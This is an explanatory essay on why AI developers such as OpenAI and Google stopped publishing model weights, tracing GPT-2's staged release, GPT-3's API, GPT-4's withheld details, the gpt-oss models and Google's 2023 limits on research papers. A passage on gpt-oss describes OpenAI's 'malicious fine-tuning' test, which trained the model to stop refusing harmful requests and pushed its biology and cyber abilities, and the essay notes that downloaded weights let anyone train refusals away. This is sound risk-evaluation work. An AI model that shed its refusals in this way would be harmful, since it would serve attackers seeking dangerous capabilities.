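# When AI developers stop releasing model weights: OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, Meta and others compared

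## What a developer can close, and what "near the frontier" means

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, while others keep them on their own computers and sell access. Several well-known developers now share less than they used to. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 but kept GPT-4 to itself in 2023. Google, whose researchers had published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, began limiting the publication of research papers in 2023. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, kept publishing models but attached tighter conditions to their use. Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared its Llama models from 2023 but withheld Muse Spark in April 2026. In August 2025, however, OpenAI published two language models for download, its first since GPT-2.

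The developers held back different things, which makes it hard to read these moves as one pattern in which a developer shares its models while it is behind and stops once it draws level with the best. "Level with the best" can also mean at least three things.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes weights as the values a model learns as it is trained towards an objective set by its developers. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most practical purposes, copied the model.

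Model weights are expensive to produce. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which takes thousands of specialised chips and can take months. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a purpose, often with only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and at a small fraction of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights already has the result of pre-training and can redo the cheaper fine-tuning as they like, including to train away the refusals that the developer built in.

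A developer that keeps its weights private offers the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The developer can monitor use, block a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once, or retire the model. Retirement is common enough that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complain that it damages science, because researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has switched off.

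Publishing the weights ends all of that control. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to receive a takedown request. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers, but copies were circulating online within weeks. Very large models are a partial exception, because few people can run them outside commercial data centres, which legal requests can reach.

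A developer can release a model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. When people say that a developer "closed", they mean that it withheld the weights of its next model. Its older open models remain in circulation and slowly go out of date.

### Four things a developer can restrict

Even withholding the weights, the restriction that gets the most attention, is more a decision about a particular model than a company-wide policy. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-5 only through its own or a partner's products and interfaces, but two days before releasing it, OpenAI published the weights of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b.

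A developer can also withhold details of the network's design, the training data, the computing power and the training method. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out all of these, including the model's size, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This matters little to ordinary customers, but it hinders people who want to check what went into the model or build something comparable.

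Developers can restrict research papers separately from models, because a paper can contain ideas that aren't part of any released product. A publication limit delays or blocks such papers, as Google's rules from 2023 did, but may not change access to any existing model. A developer can also publish a paper about a model and keep the model closed. Google's researchers described Flamingo, a model that handles images and text, in a paper, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as fully closed, meaning that outsiders could not use it.

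Finally, a developer can restrict licence rights, which govern what people may legally do with weights they can still download. A licence may demand a fee for commercial use, or forbid customers to build a competitor with the model. Meta moved towards openness here, releasing the first LLaMA for non-commercial use only and then allowing commercial use of Llama 2 in July 2023. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, treat a licence as an attribute of a component such as the weights, the code or the data. A licence doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded, and it works only on people who obey it or whom the developer can find and sue. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited this.

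A developer can tighten one restriction and leave another alone. For the 2023 transparency index, Bommasani and colleagues scored ten developers on 100 questions about what each disclosed or made available for its main model. Meta's Llama 2 got full marks for access to the model but 40% for information about its data. Google's PaLM 2 matched Llama 2 on training methods, at 75%, but scored only 33% on access. BLOOM, built by a large research collaboration called BigScience, came with weights, data and code but still carried restrictions on use.

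Developers that impose one of these restrictions do tend to impose others, though. On questions about data, labour and computing power, the developers that published weights scored an average of 53%, and the others 9%. This makes it easy to treat "Google published fewer papers" as if it meant "Google closed its models", so each case has to be checked separately.

Access can also vary by audience and over time. A developer may give weights only to vetted researchers, or it may release small versions of a model first and larger ones later while it watches for misuse. The second practice, called staged release, can be mistaken for closure while the larger versions are still unreleased.

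### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". For ordinary software, the settled meaning of the term is that the author publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. This definition does not fit language models well, because the code is a small part of what determines their behaviour.

The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition for software, has written one for AI. It requires the same freedoms (to use the system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it and to share it) and then sets out what a developer must supply to make them real:

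- the weights themselves;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The developer may keep the data private if it cannot share them, but it must describe them completely. Llama does not qualify as open source because its licence restricts use and Meta supplies code for running the models but not for training them. "Open-weight" is the accurate name for Llama and for most other models that people can download. Habibi also calls Llama "open source", so the findings in *Open Sourcing GPTs* are about open-weight models.

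The definition of open source matters here because a developer that published weights under a narrow licence, without data or training code, never practised open source in the full sense and so cannot have abandoned it. It can still stop publishing weights, which is the change worth looking for in most of the developers in question.

### Three measures of nearness

"Frontier" here means the capability of the best models available from any developer at a given date. When people say a developer is getting near it, they are referring to one of three quantities.

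Absolute capability is a model's score on a fixed test. Distance from the frontier is the best score of any model at the time minus the model's score. Lead over open models is the model's score minus that of the best open-weight model available when it came out. In the statistics, Habibi separates absolute capability, *Q*, from lead over open models, *Q* − *Q*\*, where *Q*\* is the score of the best open model.

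They can differ widely. Suppose a developer releases three flagship models a year apart, each its most capable at the time.

| Flagship | Its score | Best model of any kind | Best open-weight model | Distance from the frontier | Lead over open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 | 35 | 8 | 15 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 65 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 92 | 82 | 12 | −2 |

C is the most capable of the three, B is the closest to the frontier, and A has the largest lead over the open models of its day. If the developer kept A and B closed and published the weights of C, it became more open as its models advanced, so the supposed pattern fails when judged by absolute capability. The pattern still holds when judged by the lead over open models, because the developer released weights only after better ones were openly available.

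Absolute capability is a poor test for a single developer. Scores nearly always rise from one flagship to the next, so a developer that closes at any time, for any reason, will have closed "as its models improved". Distance and lead can move in either direction, so they can contradict the pattern.

OpenAI's two releases in August 2025 illustrate these measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. An open-weight Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published in July scores about 146. GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI kept, scores 150, about four points higher. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 141, five points below the Qwen3 model. This is suggestive, but it covers only one developer's releases in one week.

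All three quantities are less precise than they look in a table. For one thing, distance can be measured in points or in months, and the number of points per month varies. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on Epoch AI's index and came out more than eight months apart, while the leading open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the frontier by eight points on average but by only four months. Frontier scores rise in jumps with flat periods between them, so the same gap in points can correspond to a short or a long gap in time.

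The size of the gap also depends on the test. The leading open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using a single number because it hides which capabilities the models have. The scores also have wide margins of error, so a lead of two or three points may not be real. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, has a central estimate of 155 on the index, but its range of about 151 to 164 includes the central estimates of most of its strongest rivals that spring.

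### One developer's path and the field's

The question is whether a developer shares less of its flagship than it did of earlier ones when the new flagship is closer to the frontier or further ahead of the open-weight models.

The word "flagship" is needed because a count of open models can mislead. According to Habibi, Google keeps its largest models closed while it continues to publish smaller ones. A developer could publish more models every year and still withhold its most important one. To count as closing, a developer must also have published weights at some point. A company that never did has nothing to close, however near the frontier it comes, so its record is not evidence for or against the pattern.

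The field as a whole can become less open without any developer changing its policy. Suppose four developers publish everything and continue to do so, but two newcomers that publish nothing overtake them. The best models are then closed. If instead the old leaders close one after another while new entrants release the weights of strong models, the public may end up with better open models than before.

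This limits what the broader evidence can settle. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that transparency was in decline, but their scores cover ten developers in one year, so they can't be used to trace how any developer changed over time. Statistical comparisons across many models have a related weakness. If one found that closed models tend to have larger leads over open ones, the same result could appear because every developer had kept one policy throughout and the secretive ones built better models. Telling these possibilities apart requires following the same developer from one flagship model to the next and recording what it shared and where it stood each time.

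## OpenAI: from GPT-2's staged release to closed GPT-4

OpenAI is the best-known developer to have published its flagship model's weights and then stopped doing so. Critics often accuse it of breaking a founding promise, so this section begins with what the founders actually promised.

### The founding statement and the 2016 email

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding statement, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and said it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015), reporting the launch on 11 December, contrasted this with corporate labs, which often published papers but ultimately followed commercial interests.

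The list does not include trained models, and "encourage" allows exceptions. The founders had already discussed one exception. On 20 November 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed his co-founder Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

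A better-known email dates from 2 January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was responding to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore expected that "it will make sense to start being less open" as powerful AI drew nearer. He took OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought this did not oblige OpenAI to publish the science. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever's email also said that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

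OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024, days after Musk sued. It chose the email to help its own case, and Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of what he had agreed to. The email is still useful because Sutskever wrote it years before OpenAI had a product to protect. He predicted that OpenAI would share less as AI became more powerful, regardless of how it compared with its rivals.

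In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private over safety concerns. Its 2018 Charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Ten months later, OpenAI cited this prediction when it limited the release of its language model GPT-2.

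### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and was trained to predict the next word using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The post introducing it, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists record scores on a range of language-modelling tests. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 was right 63% of the time, against a previous record of 59%. It was at the frontier of general-purpose text generation, but it was far behind specialised systems at answering questions and summarising, and even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable.

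OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

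In its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months and did not commit to releasing the larger versions. An observer in March could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI would never release those versions. MIT Technology Review describes "staged release" as a revised position that OpenAI adopted in May, but OpenAI's later accounts read as though it had chosen a staged release from the start.

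| Date in 2019 | Largest version with public weights | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text; a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release; a template contract for sharing models privately |
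| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and older articles use those figures. Synced (2019) dates the final release to 5 November, so the full model's weights stayed private for a little under nine months.

People disagreed about the decision from the start. The EFF, a digital-rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. He set out the case for release because he thought it had received little careful attention, but did not say which side was right.

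### What the outside studies found

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main account of the episode, describes partnerships with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. The template contract gave OpenAI some control over these outside studies. A partner had to show OpenAI its manuscript 30 days before submission and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

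At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs. They generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes, picked the three or four most readable, and asked people whether they found them credible. About 66% did for the 355-million-parameter version, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for real articles. Because a person had chosen the outputs, the experiment measured how credible GPT-2's text could be if a propagandist selected the best of it.

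A follow-up study by Kreps and McCain replaced human selection with an automated pipeline, which is closer to how spam is mass-produced. They combined readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score out of 10. The three versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Readers who noticed factual errors often excused them because the story seemed plausible, which partly explains why the less accurate small model did nearly as well.

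OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The increase from the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. Comparing each version only with the one before is sensible for judging what the latest release adds, but a developer that does this can release a whole series of models without any single step looking large.

The Middlebury researchers found more cause for concern. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist. They compared each model's most distinctive words and tested whether the outputs clustered by ideology, and found that the generated text was substantively consistent with its source material. Fine-tuning also made the output harder for an existing detector to catch. The detector flagged only a small share of the fakes,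 but it almost never flagged genuine writing, so a platform would have grounds to suspect an account if even one or two per cent of its posts were flagged.

OpenAI's detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, on a test set that was half human and half machine-written. Its flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector erred equally often in both directions, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 human-written posts, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

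Finally, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Most people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues concede that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe. The public also had only the smaller versions while OpenAI was watching, so the absence of misuse provided little direct evidence about the largest.

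The evidence on whether to release the full model was mixed. The studies showed that GPT-2 could produce credible false news and extremist propaganda, and that detection was unreliable. But OpenAI was reassured because it saw no strong evidence of anyone using GPT-2 this way, the full model seemed only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and people were using GPT-2 for helpful tasks such as completing code and correcting grammar. The replications were a further reason to release the full model.

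### The replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) reports spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free use of the expensive hardware, a large cluster of its AI chips, for about a week through a research programme with few formal requirements. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he kept them private after talking to other researchers.

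Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did release their replication of GPT-2, in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the published code of GROVER, a fake-news generator built by academic researchers, and collected their own version of the training text. They valued the cloud computing, which Google again supplied, at about $50,000. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the language-modelling datasets they tried. They justified the release by arguing that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

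So a comparable model was public for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its approach had influenced some of them. GROVER's developers also held back their larger versions at first, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models. Staged release delayed public access mainly because other groups cooperated, and one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay.

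Solaiman and colleagues wrote that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since a motivated group could rebuild the larger ones. They expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills. They recommended better frameworks for weighing harms against benefits and ways for outsiders to assess models before publication. They also recommended more communication between laboratories, because OpenAI hadn't known before its announcement how soon others would publish something similar. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, reports that staged release remained contested but had supporters.

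The timing of GPT-2's release fits the idea that a developer shares a model once its lead over open models has gone. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 when it was ahead of any public model, and published it after rivals had caught up. Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters in August, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August. It presented this as a reason it might have cut the process short, but said it had kept to its plan to provide a complete test case. In May, however, it had named likely replication by others as a factor in deciding what to release. The lack of observed misuse would also have favored releasing the full model.

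### GPT-3 and the move to an API

By the time OpenAI finished its next flagship model, its finances had changed. In early 2017 its leaders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, or AGI) would take billions of dollars of computing. That July, Sutskever proposed raising the number of specialised chips in OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 and listed "the best AI results each year" among its requirements. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company, fell out with Musk over control of it, and eventually announced one without him.

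The order of events matters for anyone who wants to explain OpenAI's closure by its need for money:

- February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2.
- March 2019: it announces OpenAI LP, a company inside the non-profit that can take investment but caps investors' returns.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2.
- May 2020: Microsoft announces a supercomputer built for OpenAI, and OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
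- June 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights.
- September 2020: Microsoft obtains a licence to use GPT-3 in its own products, while OpenAI's other customers keep their access to the API.

OpenAI restricted GPT-2 before Microsoft invested and released it afterwards, so the investment can't explain the restriction. It could help explain the later decision to restrict GPT-3, whose commercial launch TechTalks read as a sign that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company.

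GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. When OpenAI (2020) launched an API instead of publishing the weights, it gave three reasons for the choice.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas small firms could also benefit from an API. Third, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the model, and it could withdraw API access if a use turned out to be harmful but could not recall downloaded weights.

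The size argument is the weakest of these. It explains why OpenAI should run a service, but a developer can run a service and also publish the weights. The argument leaves out competition, since publishing the weights would have let other large companies host GPT-3 for their own customers, perhaps at a lower price. The revenue argument does give a reason to withhold the weights, and OpenAI put it first.

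The misuse argument follows fairly naturally from OpenAI's earlier worry that it couldn't take GPT-2 back once released. To use GPT-3 in an application, customers had to pass a review covering who would use the application, how open-ended it was and how they planned to prevent abuse. OpenAI refused or ended access for harassment, spam and deception.

OpenAI's text-generation API was in tension with the company's own earlier analysis. A few months before, Solaiman and colleagues had observed that producing convincing text without close human supervision was still difficult, which created an incentive for someone to build a public API for generating it at scale. They called such an API a substantial threat because easy-to-use tools let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI's API also used a far stronger model than GPT-2. Whether it was safer than publishing weights depended on how well OpenAI vetted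 its customers, which outsiders could not easily check.

Later events gave the argument some support. In a comment to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and cut off several state-linked hacking groups that were using its models. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI detecting it. But the example doesn't show how much damage the groups would have done with an open model.

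OpenAI also disclosed more about GPT-3 than about its successor, GPT-4. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and layout, the mixture of training data and the computing power used. Other organisations could therefore build something similar, and by 2022 several had published weights for models of about the same size, including BLOOM. OpenAI had published GPT-2 once open models caught up with it, but it kept GPT-3 closed when the same thing happened. By then, GPT-3 was a product with paying customers.

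OpenAI still published the weights of some models in these years, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Looking back in 2024, it described both as state of the art. So OpenAI did not withhold a model simply because the model was close to the frontier in its field. The models it consistently withheld were its flagship language models, which it sold.

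### GPT-4: closing the technical details

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it continued to withhold the weights and also stopped describing in detail how it had built the model. The GPT-4 technical report identifies the model as a Transformer that OpenAI pre-trained on public and licensed data to predict the next word, then fine-tuned with human feedback. The report omits the model's size, further details of its architecture and training method, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI constructed the dataset.

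OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report. It planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report is long and covers test results, a method for predicting a large model's performance from much smaller ones, and the risks that OpenAI and its outside testers had found. It includes very little that would help anyone reproduce GPT-4.

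Sutskever defended the decision in an interview with The Verge that week. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and that many others wanted to do the same. He acknowledged that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but expected that to change. When asked about OpenAI's earlier practice of sharing research, he said the company had been wrong. He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

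This is close to his 2016 email, which correctly predicted that OpenAI would become less open. In the email, he expected the reason to be the danger of powerful AI in the wrong hands. In 2023 he said the main reason was competition, so he has so far been only partly right about the cause.

Critics replied that the secrecy also damaged safety. Ben Schmidt, then at the data company Nomic AI, pointed out that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge its biases and decide where not to use it. William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, worried that other companies would copy OpenAI and stop publishing. Withholding details of the training method serves both safety and OpenAI's competitive interests, because those details could help a rival or a hostile government build a dangerous model. A description of the training data seems more likely to help a competitor than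 to help someone misuse GPT-4.

OpenAI's later assessments also weaken the safety reason for withholding GPT-4's weights. In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that not even its most capable models at the time rated as especially risky, and that its study of GPT-4's usefulness for creating biological threats had found no significant added risk. This doesn't make the original caution unreasonable, because OpenAI had to decide before it had those results and could not have taken the weights back if the results had been bad. But OpenAI still kept GPT-4 closed after it had the results a year later.

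### gpt-oss: a partial return

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models. Altman acknowledged that DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model that spring. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that value was moving from models to the systems organisations build around them. An open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want ChatGPT or its API.

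On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after postponing their release twice over the summer, the second time to run more safety tests. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify them commercially. OpenAI withheld the training data and training code.

OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with o3 and o4-mini, closed reasoning models it had released in April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80%, against 81% for o4-mini and 83% for o3. It was noticeably worse at recalling facts, giving false answers about half the time on a test of questions about real people, compared with a little over a third for o4-mini. When OpenAI returned to publishing language model weights with gpt-oss, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 already ranked higher on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI released the stronger, closed GPT-5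 two days later.

OpenAI told the NTIA in 2024 that developers should test what a malicious person could turn an open-weight model into, since people who download the weights can modify them. It did this in its main risk test before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. They called the procedure malicious fine-tuning and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

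For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code in capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then compared the resulting models with o3 and the strongest open-weight models from other developers.

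Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI's safety advisers therefore concluded that the modified model was also below "High". It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some of the biological tests, but the researchers did not think the difference was large enough to substantially advance what people could already do with open weights.

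This test is more demanding than the forum monitoring in 2019 because OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, with better tools and more training expertise than most attackers would have. It is limited because OpenAI set both the threshold and the procedure, and because the result describes only what its researchers could get from the model in mid-2025. Outsiders may find better methods later, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if they do.

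The comparison with other open-weight models also makes a model's lead over them a direct factor in whether to release it. If a developer asks how much a release would add to what is already public, a model that trails the best open one will nearly always look safer than one that is far ahead. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk in biology as a precaution and kept it closed. Safety concerns and commercial interests would therefore both have led OpenAI to publish gpt-oss and withhold GPT-5 that week.

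In October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight language models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which sort content according to a written policy the user supplies, such as a forum's rules on harassment. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models, so they gave the public a new tool but did not bring OpenAI's open models closer in capability to its flagship.

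## Google: limits on research papers from 2023

Google's best-known move away from openness came in February 2023, when it began to limit its research papers. Its strongest language models were already closed, so the change did not take away any model that the public could download. Google's position relative to its rivals had been different when it restricted those models.

### Weights for BERT and T5, only papers for LaMDA and PaLM

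In June 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. Most earlier language systems processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel and makes it practical to train on far more text. The paper gave enough detail for others to build a Transformer, and OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later.

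Google also released trained models. In late 2018 it published the weights of BERT, a model for interpreting text, whose larger version had 340 million parameters. In October 2019 it introduced T5, which treats every task, such as translating or summarising, as turning one piece of text into another. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding that month. Google published T5's weights, code and training data. Both models set records on standard tests of language understanding, so Google was sharing the weights of leading models. T5 may have seemed less worrying than GPT-2 because Google built it to answer questions and convert text, whereas GPT-2 specialised in continuing a passage at length.

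Google did not release the weights of its next large models, LaMDA and PaLM, but it described them in long papers in January and April 2022. LaMDA, a model for conversation, had 137 billion parameters, and PaLM, a general-purpose model, had 540 billion. According to the PaLM paper, the model beat earlier large models, including GPT-3, on 28 of 29 English-language tasks. So in the spring of 2022, Google was still publishing how it had built a frontier model, even though it kept the weights closed.

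Google was also slow to let the public use these models through its own services. A Google spokesman, quoted in FOX Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day, and that Google had to be more careful than smaller start-ups. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the company was struggling to decide how much risk to take. Both were talking about launching a chatbot, not about publishing weights. But Google had even more reason to withhold LaMDA's weights, since it could switch the model off only while it ran on Google's own servers. Google was not yet selling access to either model, so it had no sales of them to protect.

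Google kept publishing smaller models in this period. In October 2022 it released the weights of Flan-T5, a version of T5 with up to 11 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Google was therefore already keeping its flagship models closed and releasing smaller ones before ChatGPT came out and before its own publication policy changed.

### The February 2023 rule

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became popular. Google had no public equivalent. By 1 February 2023, O'Brien was describing Google as the company that had to catch up (*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, 2023). Five days later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. At first, only a select group of "trusted testers" could use it (Fortune, 2023).

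That same month, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time head of AI, told staff at a quarterly meeting of the company's research division that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Until then, Dean had run the division much like a university department and encouraged researchers to publish widely.

The *Washington Post* broke this story in early May 2023, citing two people who knew what Dean had said at the meeting and spoke anonymously because the information was private. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* excerpts the account. The newspaper also interviewed 11 current and former employees about a wider push to launch products faster. Other outlets repeated the story, including FOX Business in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* and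 the Swedish site Feber in *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, but both relied on the *Post*. FOX Business asked Google for comment and did not report a reply. The evidence for Dean's exact rule therefore comes from two unnamed people, and no written version is public. It is unclear, for example, whether the rule covered every paper or only those with commercial value, or what happened to research that never became a product.

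Google published its paper on LaMDA in January 2022 and began testing its LaMDA chatbot, Bard, with outsiders in February 2023. Competitors could therefore study the method for 13 months before Google had a public chatbot based on it. Dean wanted to reverse this order, and under the new rule the chatbot would have come before the paper. The rule could not keep the Transformer from competitors, because it had already been public for almost six years.

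Google was already at the frontier in April 2022, when it published its detailed paper on PaLM. It restricted papers in February 2023, after OpenAI had overtaken it in products. This timing does not fit the idea that a developer shares less as it approaches the frontier. It isn't clear that OpenAI had also overtaken Google in underlying capability by then, since GPT-4 did not come out until March. Google may have restricted papers because it realised how much money a chatbot could make, and therefore how much its research was worth to others. It could have realised this whether it was ahead of other developers or behind them.

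### What Google disclosed about PaLM and PaLM 2

Google announced PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, on 10 May 2023, less than a week after the *Post* published its story. It was already using the model in Bard and other products when it released the technical report. Google disclosed much less in that report than it had in the PaLM report a year earlier.

| | PaLM (April 2022) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
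| Size | 540 billion parameters | "Significantly smaller" than PaLM; no figure |
| Network design | Number and width of layers, and changes from the standard Transformer | A Transformer; further details withheld |
| Training data | 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with the share from each type of source | Types of source and the mix of non-English languages; no total |
| Computing power | 6,144 of Google's AI chips; total computation given | More computation than PaLM; no figure |
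| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

The PaLM 2 report still contained some research. Google's researchers tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data, and found that the two should grow at about the same rate. But nobody could use the report to work out PaLM 2's size or reproduce the model with any confidence.

Dean's rule covered when to publish, so it does not directly explain why Google left out these details. OpenAI had omitted much the same information from its GPT-4 report two months earlier, and Google may have followed its example. Outsiders lost information but not access, since they had never been able to run PaLM either.

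### The six-month embargo reported in 2025

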